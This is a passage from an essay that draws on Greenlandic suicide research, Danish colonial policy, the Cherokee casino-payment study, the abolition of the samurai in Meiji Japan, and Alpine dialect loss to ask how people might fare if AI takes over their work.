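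Nuuk did not remain the worst place in Greenland for suicide, as it should have if modern town life drove people to despair by robbing them of meaning. Bjerregaard and Larsen suggest that the capital went through the upheaval first and then became richer, while the east went through it later and stayed poor, though they admit that their data do not directly support this. They also cite research in which young Greenlanders no longer find town life alienating and value the freedom it gives them. Village life, which is closer to the old way of living, evidently did not protect women on the west coast. Among women in the villages there, the share with recent suicidal thoughts rose from 7 to 15 per cent between surveys in 1993–94 and 2005–10, while in Nuuk and the other west-coast towns it stayed at about 9 per cent.

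Some of the difference may come from who moves. Ambitious or healthier people might leave for Nuuk, which would lower the rate there and raise it elsewhere even if living in either place had no effect on suicide risk. East Greenland also has only about 3,100 people, so one additional death a year raises its rate by 32 per 100,000. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it has lasted since the 1980s.

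The recovery in Nuuk is encouraging, but it may not carry over to AI displacement. Nuuk has a university, government offices, a large hospital and a wider range of jobs than the rest of the country, so its young people could train for work that the new society needed. If AI systems did that work too, a society could go through the same upheaval without its people gaining new roles.

### The 2014 survey and what happened in childhood

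Death registers contain little about a person's life, so Bjerregaard and Larsen used a national health survey from 2014. Of the people invited, 63 per cent took part, and 1,841 Inuit filled in a confidential questionnaire. Its questions covered whether they had ever seriously considered suicide and, if so, whether this was within the last year. Others covered alcohol problems in their childhood home and sexual abuse before the age of 13.

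About 24 per cent of men who had suffered sexual abuse had recently thought of suicide, against 9 per cent of other men. Among women the figures were 18 and 6 per cent. Bjerregaard and Larsen express these differences as odds ratios. The odds were about 24 to 76 for the abused men and 9 to 91 for the others, which gives a ratio of roughly three. After they adjusted for birth year and the other factors in their model, the odds ratio for sexual abuse was 3.0 for men and 4.1 for women. For men who had often seen alcohol problems at home, it was 3.8. These estimates are imprecise, and the true ratio for alcohol among men could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 9.3.

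Alcohol dropped out of the model for women once sexual abuse was included, but it may still have harmed them. Women who had often seen alcohol problems at home had 3.5 times the odds of having suffered sexual abuse, and men 4.8 times. Bjerregaard and Larsen say that the abuser was usually not a close relative, and that more often parents who drank had lost control of what happened in the house.

The timing of alcohol problems also fits that of youth suicide. Among people born in 1950, 12 per cent had often seen alcohol problems at home, compared with 29 per cent of those born in 1975–79, who were children when alcohol consumption was near its peak. Consumption fell steeply after 1987, and Seidler and colleagues found lower youth suicide rates among people born in the 1990s than among those born in the previous three decades.

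This suggests a chain of causes that need not include a loss of meaning: alcohol became legal, parents drank, children suffered, and some of those children later killed themselves. The settlement at Edward River had a similar history with its beer canteens. Lost purpose may explain why people drank so much, but long before the towns and the wage work, colonial officials had reported that Greenlanders who got hold of alcohol drank it to get drunk. Easy access to alcohol may explain a good deal of what followed.

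The survey asked people about their childhoods and their present state of mind at the same time, and someone in distress may remember childhood differently. People who refuse surveys may also be the most at risk. When Bjerregaard and Larsen followed up an earlier survey, people who had not taken part accounted for about two-thirds of the later suicides in their age group, while people who had reported suicidal thoughts accounted for only 14 per cent. Answers about suicidal thoughts therefore measure general distress but predict suicide poorly.

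Once suicide is common, it may also lead to more suicide. *Suicide loss of a close family member in childhood and suicide later* (Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues, 2026) followed 25,663 Inuit born between 1983 and 2012. Those who had lost their mother to suicide before they were ten were 3.4 times as likely to die by suicide as children whose mothers were alive. The figure was 2.4 for the loss of a brother or sister and 1.9 for the loss of a father. But few children had such a loss, and even those with both parents alive later had a suicide rate of 115 per 100,000, so early bereavement in the family can explain only a small part of the total. The loss of friends and more distant relatives might explain more, since about 60 per cent of Greenlanders have lost a friend or family member to suicide, but the registers do not cover friendships.

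None of this research measured whether people felt that their lives had a point. *Beyond geopolitics* links the deaths to identity loss among the young, which is plausible, but it doesn't measure identity loss. The survey also had no questions about discrimination. Bjerregaard and Larsen acknowledge this and add that no health study in Greenland had ever included it, although studies of the Sami in Norway had linked perceived discrimination to poor health. They had good data on alcohol and abuse but hardly any on subtle colonial pressures, so their conclusion about those pressures is an inference from timing.

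### How benign was it?

Bjerregaard and Larsen say the colonizers imposed a sense of their own superiority. They report that in 2013 people born in Greenland earned on average 151,000 kroner a year, against 277,000 for residents born elsewhere. Education and type of job could account for some of that gap. The birthplace criterion is clearer evidence of unequal treatment. From 1964 until around 1990, this rule set lower basic pay for public employees born in Greenland than for Danes who did the same work. Greenlanders trained for the new society and then found that it officially valued them less, during the same decades in which the suicide rate rose.

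In 1951, Danish authorities took 22 Inuit children to Denmark to bring them up as a Danish-speaking elite. Danish families adopted six of them. The others returned to Greenland, where they lived in a children's home rather than with their parents, and some had forgotten their parents' language. Denmark apologized in 2020. The scheme was tiny compared with Canada's boarding schools and cannot have had much direct effect on national suicide rates, but it shows what officials thought a Greenlandic child should become.

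The contraceptive campaign was far larger. From the 1960s, Danish doctors fitted Greenlandic women and girls with coils, often without asking them. Lekvall (2025), a legal scholar, writes that a Danish podcast revealed the campaign to the public in May 2022, six years after Bjerregaard and Larsen published their verdict. The official investigation that followed, summarized in EJIL: Talk!'s *Repairing and Re-pairing* (2026), found that at least 4,070 women and girls had received a coil by the end of 1970. That was about half of those of childbearing age, and some were only 12. Most of the 354 women who testified said they had not consented. The apparent aim was to slow population growth that better health care had helped cause.

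Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, apologized in August and September 2025 and called the campaign "systematic discrimination", as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Women This Week* reported. In August 2026 Denmark approved payments of 300,000 kroner (about $46,500) to each victim. The Greenlandic government had meanwhile asked four experts whether the campaign was genocide. Nobody in this dispute denies that doctors violated the women's human rights, but the experts split into two pairs, as AP's *Reports split over whether forced contraception of Greenlandic women and girls constituted* (2026) describes. One pair concluded that it was not genocide because they found no evidence that anyone intended to destroy the population. The other pair could not determine intent from the contraception cases alone and left the question open. The government accepted only the second pair's report.

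The official findings also extend beyond contraception. In June 2026 the Danish human rights institute recommended redress for everyone who had suffered systematic violations because they were Inuit, according to *Orientering nr. 12/2026* (2026), a briefing from Rigsombudsmanden i Grønland, Denmark's representative in Nuuk. An independent expert who reported to the UN Human Rights Council in 2025 found that Greenlandic people faced structural discrimination and stereotyping.

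"Benign" is therefore the wrong word, even as a comparison, because fitting a device inside a girl's body without her consent is violence, whatever the doctor felt about it. The campaign also took away the decision whether to have children, which people had not agreed to give up. It is unlikely to have directly caused most of the suicides, since young men had by far the highest rates, but no study has looked for a connection. Still, Greenland cannot serve as a case of despair without violence. It shows only that suicide on this scale can happen without war, wholesale loss of land, the loss of a language, or life as a minority in one's own country.

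### Fanon on inferiority

One of the women, Inger Platou, woke from what she had thought was a minor operation and found that she had a coil. She told Reuters (2026) that the women "were treated like animals". She also said that Greenlanders defer to authority "because we are colonial children", a habit that does not need a doctor or a policeman to enforce it.

The psychiatrist Frantz Fanon came from Martinique, a Caribbean colony that France made a full part of the republic in 1946, much as Denmark did with Greenland seven years later. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), he argued that colonized people's feeling of inferiority starts with their economic position, not with a natural weakness. They see who owns things and who gives orders, and gradually accept the colonizer's explanation that they are worth less. From then on they judge themselves by a standard they can never meet, because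 the standard is being white.

Much of Fanon's evidence concerns everyday manners. People in Martinique gained status by speaking French like the French and looked down on those who spoke Creole. French doctors used baby talk with Black patients, and some of them meant it kindly. Fanon saw this as part of the harm, even without violence or theft, because the doctor had decided in advance what sort of person the patient was.

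Much of Greenland's administration and education was in Danish, which put Greenlanders who spoke only Greenlandic at a disadvantage in their own country. In a 1963 study, Greenlanders and Danes each complained that the other group treated them differently, sometimes to the point of discrimination. A young man in Nuuk in 1975 could have lived in a better house than his grandfather had and still have learned at school and at work to see Danes as the competent people.

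Fanon also thought equality is worth less when it is given. France had freed its slaves, and he argued that people whose master frees them without a fight never learn what they are worth to themselves or to the master. This is the most doubtful part of the book, since people can surely enjoy rights they didn't fight for. But it points to a weakness in any plan for a powerful group to look after everyone else, however generously.

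Contempt does not easily explain where suicide was worst. Nuuk, where many Danes lived, recovered, while remote East Greenland did worst. Contempt from wealthier Greenlanders in the west may have played a part there, but nobody has measured it. Fanon relied on his own experience, his patients and novels, and Martinique had slavery until 1848, so he was describing contempt that followed violence. He makes it believable that contempt harms people without new violence, but his account can't show how much of the harm in Greenland it caused. It is also unclear how far his account applies to AI, because people might come to feel inferior to machines even if nobody looks down on them. Some Go players and mathematicians may already feel this way.

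### What casino money did for Cherokee children

The Greenlandic evidence doesn't show whether more money would have helped. The Great Smoky Mountains Study in North Carolina comes closer to an experiment on that question. Jane Costello and colleagues followed 1,420 children from a rural region, aged 9 to 13 at the start. A quarter were American Indian, mostly from the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose ancestors had managed to stay in the mountains when the US government expelled most Cherokee in the 1830s. Interviewers assessed the children's mental health every year from 1993 to 2000.

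About halfway through the study, a casino opened on the reservation, and the tribe began dividing part of the profits equally among all its members. By 2001 each member received about $6,000 a year. Because families did nothing to earn the money, the usual objection to studies of poverty, that troubled parents both earn less and have troubled children, mostly does not apply.

*Relationships Between Poverty and Psychopathology* (Costello et al., 2003) compared children whose families the payments had lifted out of poverty with children who stayed poor and children who had never been poor. Before the casino, both groups of poor children averaged more than four psychiatric symptoms, against 2.75 for those who had never been poor. Afterwards, symptoms among the children who were no longer poor fell to the level of the never-poor group, while the children who were still poor did not improve. Most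 of the effect seemed to come from parents having more time to supervise their children.

The improvement was confined to behaviour such as fighting, stealing and defying adults. Symptoms of anxiety and depression, which are closer to despair, did not change.

Later results were more favourable. In 2010 Costello and colleagues reported on the same people as young adults. Among the Cherokee who had been youngest when the payments began, and so had lived with them longest before leaving home, 31 per cent had a psychiatric disorder, compared with about 41 per cent of the older groups. The difference was largest for alcohol and cannabis problems. In 2022 William Copeland and colleagues published a follow-up at age 30, which did find fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression among those whose families had received the money. The effect on mood may have needed time, or it may have come indirectly,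 through less drinking and fewer arrests. But other researchers found that accidental deaths among the Cherokee rose in the months when the large payments arrived.

The casino brought jobs as well as money, and the tribe owned it, so its members decided through their own government what to do with the profits. Pride, control or work might therefore explain some of the apparent effect of income. Costello and colleagues could partly check this, because some non-Indian families in the study also left poverty in those years without receiving a windfall, and their children's behaviour improved in a similar way. That suggests that money mattered in its own right, but whatever got these families out of poverty may also have helped their children directly.

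### Would shared AI wealth prevent despair?

A common answer to worries about AI displacement is that everyone could receive a share of the wealth AI creates. The Cherokee and Greenlandic cases give this some support. The Cherokee payments helped children through their parents, and the factors most strongly linked to suicidal thoughts in the Greenlandic survey were from childhood. Respondents in households with more possessions were also somewhat less likely to have had such thoughts, although the direction of cause is uncertain. Letting people lose their wages and giving them nothing would be dangerous.

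Greenland's experience is nonetheless a warning against assuming that money is enough. In 2013, direct subsidies from Denmark equalled about 26 per cent of Greenland's economy. For decades, Greenlanders had received hospitals, housing and public money from Denmark, a richer society that also supplied many of the skilled workers and made many of the decisions. This is uncomfortably similar to an income paid from AI profits by institutions that no longer need the people they pay. Greenlanders' living conditions improved greatly, but the suicide rate rose at the same time.

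The two cases can't show whether the Cherokee did better because they owned the source of their income. The cases differ in alcohol, isolation, the length of the study and what the researchers measured, and the Cherokee study began when the children were already at school, long after the Cherokee's worst upheavals. Ownership is still reasonable to want, because an owner can refuse a bad bargain. Some Indigenous critics of AI companies already complain that the companies take from their communities without giving them the power to refuse.

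The Cherokee parents also kept their jobs. A 2010 study of the same families found no sign that the payments made parents work less, and their children grew up around adults who had things to do and people who relied on them. The payments added to that life, whereas an AI dividend would have to make up for losing it. Nobody has followed a group of children who grew up with enough money and no expectation that anyone would need their work.

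## Meiji Japan: a way of life ended by its own leaders

Danes made most of the important decisions during Greenland's modernization, but the men who ended the samurai way of life in Japan were mostly samurai themselves. They governed an independent country, no foreign power had told them to abolish their own class, and they gave the people who lost their roles something in return. If a people can avoid this kind of loss by choosing the transformation themselves, the samurai should have avoided it.

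### Warships and treaties

For more than two centuries the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, had let in almost no Europeans except a few Dutch traders at Nagasaki. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near the capital with four American warships and delivered a written request for trade. He came back the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogun's government signed a treaty. In 1858 it signed broader ones with the United States and four European powers. These allowed foreign consuls to try their own citizens for crimes committed in Japan and prevented Japan from setting its own tariffs. Japanese people abroad had no matching privileges. Japan regained the right to try foreigners in 1899 and full control of its tariffs in 1911.

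No foreign power colonized Japan, but some used force against it. British ships shelled the city of Kagoshima in 1863, and a fleet from four countries attacked the forts at Shimonoseki in 1864, both after Japanese attacks on foreigners. Satsuma and Chōshū, the domains the foreign ships had attacked, concluded that they could not drive the foreigners out and bought Western weapons. In 1868 they overthrew the shogun in the name of the young Meiji emperor, and a group of fairly young samurai took charge of the new government.

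### How the government abolished the samurai

The samurai were a hereditary class of about 1.9 million people, including families, or 5 to 6 per cent of the population. Only they were allowed to wear two swords, and their lords paid them rice stipends, which passed from father to son. Japan had been at peace for so long that most samurai worked as officials, clerks or guards, but they still trained with weapons and thought of themselves as warriors.

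In 1871 the government replaced the lords' domains with prefectures under its own governors. The lords lost their armies, so their samurai no longer served them. A conscription law of January 1873 made men of every class liable for military service at twenty. In the proclamation announcing the law, Japan's own leaders expressed contempt for the old warriors, calling them arrogant idlers who lived off other people and sometimes killed without punishment.

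Many farmers did not want to replace the samurai as soldiers. In the spring of 1873, riots against conscription spread across at least ten prefectures, partly because of a rumour that the government would take people's blood. Rioters also objected to compulsory schooling and to equal status for the former outcasts, some of whom they murdered.

The stipends took up about a third of government spending. The government first taxed them and offered to buy them out, and in August 1876 it compulsorily converted them all into bonds. Some 313,000 people received bonds worth about 174 million yen in all. The 500 or so with the largest incomes, mainly former lords, got an average of 60,000 yen. Most of the others, about 262,000 people, got an average of 415 yen at 7 per cent interest. The interest came to 29 yen a year, perhaps a third of what a labourer in Tokyo earned.

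In March of that year, the government had also banned everyone except former lords, soldiers and police from wearing swords in public. Many swordsmiths turned to making cutlery.

### How the samurai fared

Many samurai did well. The new state needed officials, army officers, policemen and teachers, and samurai could read and write and were used to office work. Fukuzawa Yukichi, the second son of a low-ranking samurai, translated Western ideas, ran a school that is now Keio University, and started a newspaper in 1882, as Sugiyama recounts in *Fukuzawa Yukichi and Civilization*. A change in the banking law let people buy bank shares with their bonds, and former lords and samurai came to own most of the shares in the new national banks.

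Others sold their bonds, or put the money into businesses they didn't know how to run. "Samurai business methods" became a byword for failure. The bonds also lost value after 1877, when the government printed money to pay for a war and the price of rice roughly doubled. A fixed payment to people displaced by AI could lose its value in the same way. The government also offered loans and land to poor samurai, and settled some as farmer-soldiers in Hokkaido on land taken from the Ainu.

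The government fought the war against rebel samurai. In October 1876 nearly 200 men in Kumamoto, angry about the sword ban, attacked the local garrison. They used swords and spears because they considered guns foreign. A few months later Saigō Takamori led a much larger rebellion that began in Satsuma. He had helped overthrow the shogun and abolish the domains before he left the government in 1873. His men besieged Kumamoto castle, but its garrison of conscripts held out. By the time Saigō died in September 1877, more than 6,000 men had died on each side. Former samurai fought for the government too, some of them as policemen armed with swords.

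So the change was not peaceful, but most samurai did not rebel, and a man who wanted to remain a warrior could often do so in the new army. He was much better placed than a Crow warrior on the reservation, who gave up fighting for honour and had to live under the government that had confined him. A samurai who became an army officer served a state he could think of as his own.

Consent may explain less of the difference than it seems to. Samurai had done desk work for generations, so they had already learned to live as warriors in peacetime. They were also a small part of a people whose language, religion and family life mostly continued. In Charles Taylor's terms, a samurai's roles were more separable than those of a Crow man. Consent probably helped, but nobody can tell from this case how far a warrior class would have adapted if it had agreed to the change but had nothing else to fall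 back on.

Samurai ideals outlived the samurai class. The army taught farmers' sons the loyalty that samurai had owed their lords. When the emperor died in 1912, General Nogi Maresuke, who came from a samurai family, killed himself to follow his lord in death, and his wife died with him. The shoguns had banned this custom in the seventeenth century. In Natsume Sōseki's novel *Kokoro* (1914), a character says, half joking, that he would follow only "the spirit of Meiji" in death. *The Zeitgeist in Kokoro* (Mōri, 2020) discusses the passage in which he feels he has given new meaning to the old and useless word for the custom. He also admits that he does not really understand why Nogi died. The character is an educated man who grew up under the emperor Nogi served, so the old ethic was already becoming unintelligible in Dreyfus's sense, although it plainly made sense to Nogi.

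### Sōseki's lecture

Sōseki, born in 1867, grew up with the new Japan. In 1900 the government sent him to London to study English literature. *Natsume Sōseki and Modern Japanese Literature* (Marcus 2015) describes the two miserable years he spent there. In his diary for March 1901, he wrote that Japan was said to have woken up thirty years before, but to the sound of a fire bell (quoted in Fujino 2023, *Natsume Souseki and the Dialectic of Civilisations*). In August 1911, by then a famous novelist, he lectured on "The Civilization of Modern Japan" in the provincial city of Wakayama. *El discurso de Natsume Sóseki* (Sato 1994) contains a full translation of the lecture.

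His word for civilization, *kaika*, combines the characters for "opening" and "change". He defines it as the way human vitality expresses itself, and he thinks two habits drive it. People save effort on what they have to do, which is why they invented trains and telephones. They also like to spend effort on what they enjoy, such as long walks, fishing, billiards or philosophy.

Sōseki thinks people suffer as much as their ancestors did, although one would expect both habits to have made life easier. In his view, each improvement starts a new competition. Rickshaw pullers have to keep up with motor cars, and a man who was happy with his cigarettes sees somebody else enjoying a better brand. The competition to survive has become a competition over how to live. He calls this the paradox of civilization, and it applies to the West as well as to Japan.

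Japan also had to change under pressure from outside, he argues, whereas Western civilization had developed from within. Japan too had developed mostly from within, despite its borrowings from China and Korea, until it suddenly met a civilization two or three times as complex and far better at saving effort. From then on, it could not go through the stages of development one at a time and had to skip most of them.

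Sōseki borrows from the psychologist William James to explain why skipping steps is harmful. Attention rises to a peak and fades, and then something else takes its place. Sōseki tells his audience that they will find his talk obscure for ten minutes, get interested after half an hour, and yawn after an hour. If he kept them for three hours, he would be applying external pressure. He thinks a whole society's attention works the same way. It moves on willingly once it has had enough of one stage, but each new stage reached Japan from the West before people had finished with the last. He compares this to a banquet at which waiters take away each dish before anyone has tasted it. He says people in that position feel empty, dissatisfied and anxious, and he likens those who boast that the changes come from inside them to a boy who puffs at a cigarette and pretends to enjoy it.

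Sōseki expects that absorbing Western civilization properly would bring the Japanese to nervous exhaustion. If they try to do honestly in ten years what took the West a hundred, they need ten times the energy. A professor who really worked through one Western theory after another, without following fashion, would collapse within about ten years. The Japanese therefore have to choose between being superficial and being ill. Since they can't turn back, he says, they must for the most part swallow their tears and slide along the surface. His only advice is to change from within as far as they can without a nervous breakdown, and he admits that he has no idea how.

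He also did not want Japan to stay as it was. *View of Civilization and Quasi-Colonial Fear*, a Japanese study of his thought, quotes private notes in which he wrote that only peoples with no need to compete with foreign countries could let their development take its own course. The study concludes that he objected only to change that came from outside. "Quasi-colonial fear" is a useful name for what he felt, because Japan was not a colony but the possibility of becoming one had shaped much of what its people did.

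### The case against Sōseki

James Murdoch, Sōseki's old English teacher, had once dismissed Japan's early reforms as a "badly done translation" of the West. Twenty years later he was more cheerful about them than Sōseki was. According to Sato, he sent Sōseki a history of Japan in which he expressed satisfaction with how the reforms had turned out. By 1911 Japan had working courts, schools and railways, and it had defeated Russia in a war, which is hard to explain if its people had learned everything superficially.

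Kume Kunitake, who wrote the official record of a government mission to America and Europe in the 1870s, disliked the idea that progress meant throwing away everything old. But he thought highly of the Japanese talent for imitation, as Fukakusa explains in *Thinking about Civilization and "Progress"*. If Kume was right, people can make foreign things their own by copying them skillfully. Sōseki partly concedes this about China. Japan took its writing system and much of its religion from the continent, yet he describes its development before 1853 as mostly internal. Whether a borrowing counts as internal or external may therefore depend largely on how long ago it happened.

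Meiji literature supports Kume. Writers who knew European fiction had to work out how to write novels in something close to spoken Japanese, and Willamette University's *The Meiji Years* credits Futabatei Shimei with the first modern one, *Ukigumo*, in 1889. Sōseki was trained in classical Chinese and English, and *Natsume Sōseki* (2017), a Nippon.com profile, says that he transformed Japanese literature. He wrote thirteen novels between 1905 and 1916. John Nathan, in an *Introduction* to his work, calls each one a giant step forward, and says that they record the "paralyzing cost" of taking in a culture from outside. Good novels about emptiness show that Japanese culture was still producing something other than imitation, though they don't prove that people were not empty.

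Sōseki's evidence for nervous exhaustion is weaker than it looks. Japanese doctors diagnosed many people with neurasthenia, or "nerve fatigue", around 1900. But American doctors had made the diagnosis popular a generation earlier, and they blamed it on American civilization, which by Sōseki's account had developed from within. He had also suffered from depression since he was about 20, and may have projected his own trouble onto the whole country. He did not try to measure how common such feelings were, and had no way to do so.

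But nothing Murdoch or Kume said refutes his observation that people can adopt a change voluntarily and competently while feeling that it belongs to someone else. This is a smaller loss than the one Lear describes, and it came with hospitals and railways, but Japan's independence did not prevent it.

### Why agreement may not remove the wrong

Japan signed the treaties, but whether that made them acceptable depends on what is wrong with colonialism. In *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, the political philosopher Lea Ypi (2013) argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates or maintains a political relationship in which one people denies another equal and reciprocal terms. She thinks massacre and the theft of land are terrible, but her account does not rest on them because an explanation limited to them would miss subtler forms of colonialism. She also points out that theories of who has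 a right to land have often helped colonizers, who could say that hunters weren't really using their land.

The terms can be unequal because one people imposed the relationship on the other, or because the rules favour one side once the relationship exists. Ypi argues that better rules do not excuse imposing the relationship. She compares this to parents who force their daughter into a bad marriage, regret it, and then force her into a better one.

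Consent is therefore necessary, but Ypi calls it an imperfect guide to what people want. An offer that the other side is ready to impose by force is a threat, and people can be deceived into accepting an offer that looks honest. For example, the English text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi had Māori chiefs give up sovereignty, while the Māori text let them keep their chieftainship. Ypi wants negotiation in good faith, and she adds that if the stronger side gets a deal by manipulating a people's elite, the way it got the deal is wrong even if the deal is beneficial. She does not think a people may simply refuse all contact. Japan may have been morally wrong to turn away fair offers of trade, but that would not have entitled Perry to bring warships.

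By this standard the treaties were wrong both in how they began and in their unequal rules. Japan had corrected the rules by 1911, but it could not change how the treaties began. The abolition of the samurai is a harder case, because no foreign power demanded it. Foreign pressure explains why Japan's leaders hurried, but they chose how to respond.

The philosopher Laura Valentini argues that Ypi's account fails, and *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (van Wietmarschen, 2018) traces her objection to an ambiguity in that account. In Japan's case, much can depend on whether the wronged party is the people as a whole or each of its members. Most Japanese had no political say under the shogun, so Perry did not take it from them. If only individuals matter, it is not obvious that they suffered a new wrong. Valentini thinks colonialism is wrong because of the crimes colonizers typically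 commit. On that view, there is much less to condemn in pressure without atrocities, or in a bloodless displacement by AI.

Valentini's view is simpler, but it seems to excuse Perry too easily. A country that must accept foreign courts because it can't win a war has a complaint even if nobody fires a shot. But the objection shows that saying "Japan consented" hides a second inequality, within Japan. A few dozen men, mostly from Satsuma and Chōshū, decided for more than 30 million people. The first parliament met only in 1890, and about 1 per cent of the population could vote for it. Ypi's view accounts for this inequality, because she thinks powerful groups within a country can wrong weaker ones in the same way colonizers do.

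### Pressure from rivals over AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect the fear of falling behind to push firms and states into adopting AI. The same fear drove the Meiji reformers. A company faces milder pressure than Japan did, since it risks losing customers rather than having its city shelled. The comparison is closer for a government that expects a rival to have better weapons.

Meiji officials who said that Japan had no choice were largely right, because Japan had not started the race it joined and could not have persuaded Britain or the United States to stop. The leading AI companies and the governments behind them create a good part of the pressure they cite. When the head of one of these companies claims to have no choice, the claim partly describes pressure that the company itself puts on everyone else. Ypi mentions that Europeans set off arms races between neighbouring tribes by selling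 them guns. Each tribe bought willingly, because otherwise it would have faced armed neighbours without guns. A company that sells AI to competing firms or armies could set off a similar race between them.

Sōseki's distinction also applies differently to AI, which comes from within human society and so is change from inside for humanity as a whole. But a clerk in a country that builds no advanced AI would encounter it much as Japan encountered the steamship, as change from outside, and so would most people in the countries that do build it. They may use it well and still feel that it belongs to somebody else's civilization.

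A small group of executives, investors and officials now makes many of the decisions about AI on everyone else's behalf. Voters in democracies have more control over this group, at least formally, than Japanese farmers had over the Meiji government. To their credit, the Meiji leaders abolished privileges that their own families had enjoyed. But they gained power in the process and the former lords gained fortunes, while the samurai who received 29 yen a year had no say in the decision.

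Those leaders also stayed in charge of the changes they had started. They spent decades renegotiating the treaties and succeeded because Japan still had its own government, courts and army. Leaders who give AI systems most of the work of governing might choose just as reasonably under similar pressure, but they could find it much harder to renegotiate afterwards.

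## Dying dialects: loss through many individual choices

In Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps, young people stopped speaking their local dialects, village by village, while life there grew easier. Nobody ordered them to, whereas a few dozen leaders abolished the samurai by decree. If gradual consent softens a loss, it should have done so in Val Camonica. The case also raises the question of whether people who agree to every step have thereby agreed to the result.

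### The chestnut words of Val Camonica

*ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, by the philosopher Harvey Lederman, describes a summer he spent in the valley while dreading the day AI might take over everyone's work. People there once depended so heavily on chestnuts that one village has a "bread street" lined with chestnut trees. Porridge made from chestnut flour is called *skelt* in the village of Sellero and *pult* in Paspardo, boiled chestnuts are *tetighe*, and chestnuts dried on a grate are *biline*. Every hundred yards of the path from Sellero to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up too fast to need the names, and some buy chestnuts in a shop.

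Lederman first tried other comparisons for what AI might end. The Victorian mathematician William Shanks spent years on calculations that a machine could later do in a day. Lederman finds this sad, but he does not grieve for calculation by hand. Handwriting seemed closer because it was part of a person's style, and the dialects seemed closest because they held a record of how people had lived. Yet the old people of the valley don't wish to go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman concludes that it can be reasonable to grieve for something while knowing that its end was good on balance.

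He expects the end of needed work to be a loss of this kind. He thinks work that meets other people's needs is good in itself, so a world where machines met all those needs would lack something valuable. But he rejects the claim that nothing could make up for it. Many people hate their jobs, and he considers it a kind of narcissism to mourn the end of disease because nobody is left to cure. People would still have their families, their friends, art, and projects they set themselves, such as running a marathon. He doubts only that he could be proud of such a life, since his parents brought him up to be useful. In a reply to a reader, he says he wanted to show that many people dislike this future out of personal grief, not because they have good reasons to think it would be worse.

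The weak point is the phrase "on balance", because it covers several changes at once. Regular meals, cars and washing machines reached the valley in the same decades that the dialects declined, but people did not have to give up their dialect to use a washing machine, which works equally well in any language. Someone who is glad of the changes overall may still think that losing the dialect was a plain loss, and an avoidable one. With AI, the gains and losses may be harder to separate. A system that can find cures for most diseases can probably also do much of what doctors do, so people who want the cures might have to either accept that some human work is no longer needed or forbid the machines to do things they do well.

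Lederman is also a visitor reporting on his in-laws and their neighbours. He could not ask the people who had left the valley, who presumably did much to end the dialects. And those who gave up the dialect moved into Italian, which has its own jokes, songs and jobs, while humanity would have no other human culture to move into.

### Ladefoged and Dorian

*Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992) called on linguists to treat the disappearance of languages as an emergency. Michael Krauss warned that 90 per cent of languages would be dead or doomed within the coming century. Peter Ladefoged, who had recorded the sounds of languages all over the world, published a dissent the same year. According to Mufwene's *Language Endangerment*, he asked whether linguists were justified in condemning people who had found another language more useful than their own. Ladefoged described a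 speaker of Dahalo, a dying language in Kenya, who smiled as he said that his teenage sons spoke only Swahili. The man was proud that his sons had been to school, and Ladefoged did not think it was his place to tell him he was wrong.

Nancy Dorian, who had studied the decline of Gaelic in Scottish fishing villages since the 1960s, replied in 1993. According to Sallabank's summary in *Linguistic Diversity* (2023), Dorian argued that research that stops when people abandon a language misses later generations' efforts to get it back. Sallabank also quotes the linguist David Crystal, who found that regret is common two generations after the one that failed to pass a language on. The Dahalo father's smile is good evidence of what he thought, but not of what his grandchildren would think.

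Many descendants may not want the language back. Cornish had died out, or nearly died out, by the end of the nineteenth century, and enthusiasts revived it in the twentieth. It now has about 500 fluent speakers and a few native speakers, according to Davis's *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (2026). That is fewer than one fluent speaker for every thousand people in Cornwall. Some descendants may be glad of the change. Davis quotes the philosopher Nikhil Krishnan, who points out that languages can preserve gender hierarchies and caste distinctions that few activists would want to keep.

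The small number understates the regret, though, because a language is much easier to pass on than to recover. Parents who speak it need only talk to their children at home, while a grandchild who wants it back needs years of study. Even then, the grandchild learns a different form of the language. The linguist Suzanne Romaine, whom Davis cites, found that languages such as Irish, Basque and Hawaiian lose some of their most complex features when children learn them mainly at school.

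Ladefoged was right that a linguist who has a secure job and speaks a world language should not scold the father. But his argument covers only the people who make the choice. Most of those who will live with the result were not there to choose, and the same is true of AI.

### How free the choices were

Some languages disappeared because powerful people attacked them. In the nineteenth century, American boarding schools forced Native American children to speak English and punished them for using their own languages. Davis lists Irish and Welsh among the languages that the English suppressed.

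Mufwene doubts that punishment was the main cause. Native Americans increasingly needed English to get jobs that did not exist on the reservations, and keeping up a second language that brought in no money became tiresome. Dutch and Swedish also died out as everyday languages in the United States. In Ireland, he notes, migrant workers picked up English because they found it useful, and other people learned it from them rather than in a classroom. He also cites Dorian's own work on the Gaelic-speaking fishermen of Sutherland, in the far north of Scotland, who gave up their language because of economic pressure rather than a loss of pride in it.

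This is a persuasive account of people's everyday motives, but the economic pressure had earlier causes. Native Americans needed work outside the reservations because the United States had taken most of their land. In the early nineteenth century the Sutherland estate evicted thousands of tenants from the inland valleys to make room for sheep, and resettled many of them on the coast, where they had to learn to fish. Their descendants chose English for practical reasons, but other people had already narrowed their options.

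Immigrants offer clearer examples of people changing language voluntarily. On the blog Language on the Move (2010), the linguist Ingrid Piller calls the Dutch and Germans in post-war Australia textbook cases. But some immigrants did face pressure. In 1919, Nebraska banned teaching German and other foreign languages to young children, and the U.S. Supreme Court didn't strike down the ban until 1923. Dutch also survived when families in Australia gave it up, because millions of people in the Netherlands still spoke it.

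Italy falls somewhere in between. A 1923 school reform used dialect to teach Italian, but Mussolini's government removed dialect from primary schools in the 1930s. In *Letter to a Teacher* (1967), pupils of a small school in the Tuscan hills accused the rich of freezing the language so that they could mock or fail anyone who spoke differently. National law now recognizes twelve minority languages, but not Lombard, the group that includes the Val Camonica dialects. So a parent in the valley who spoke Italian to a child may have been sparing the child some embarrassment as well as opening up better jobs. The contempt was fairly mild, because most Italians of that generation had grown up with a dialect.

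Parents also often don't know what they are choosing. Sallabank writes that they start using the more useful language at home without realizing that their children are not learning the other one.

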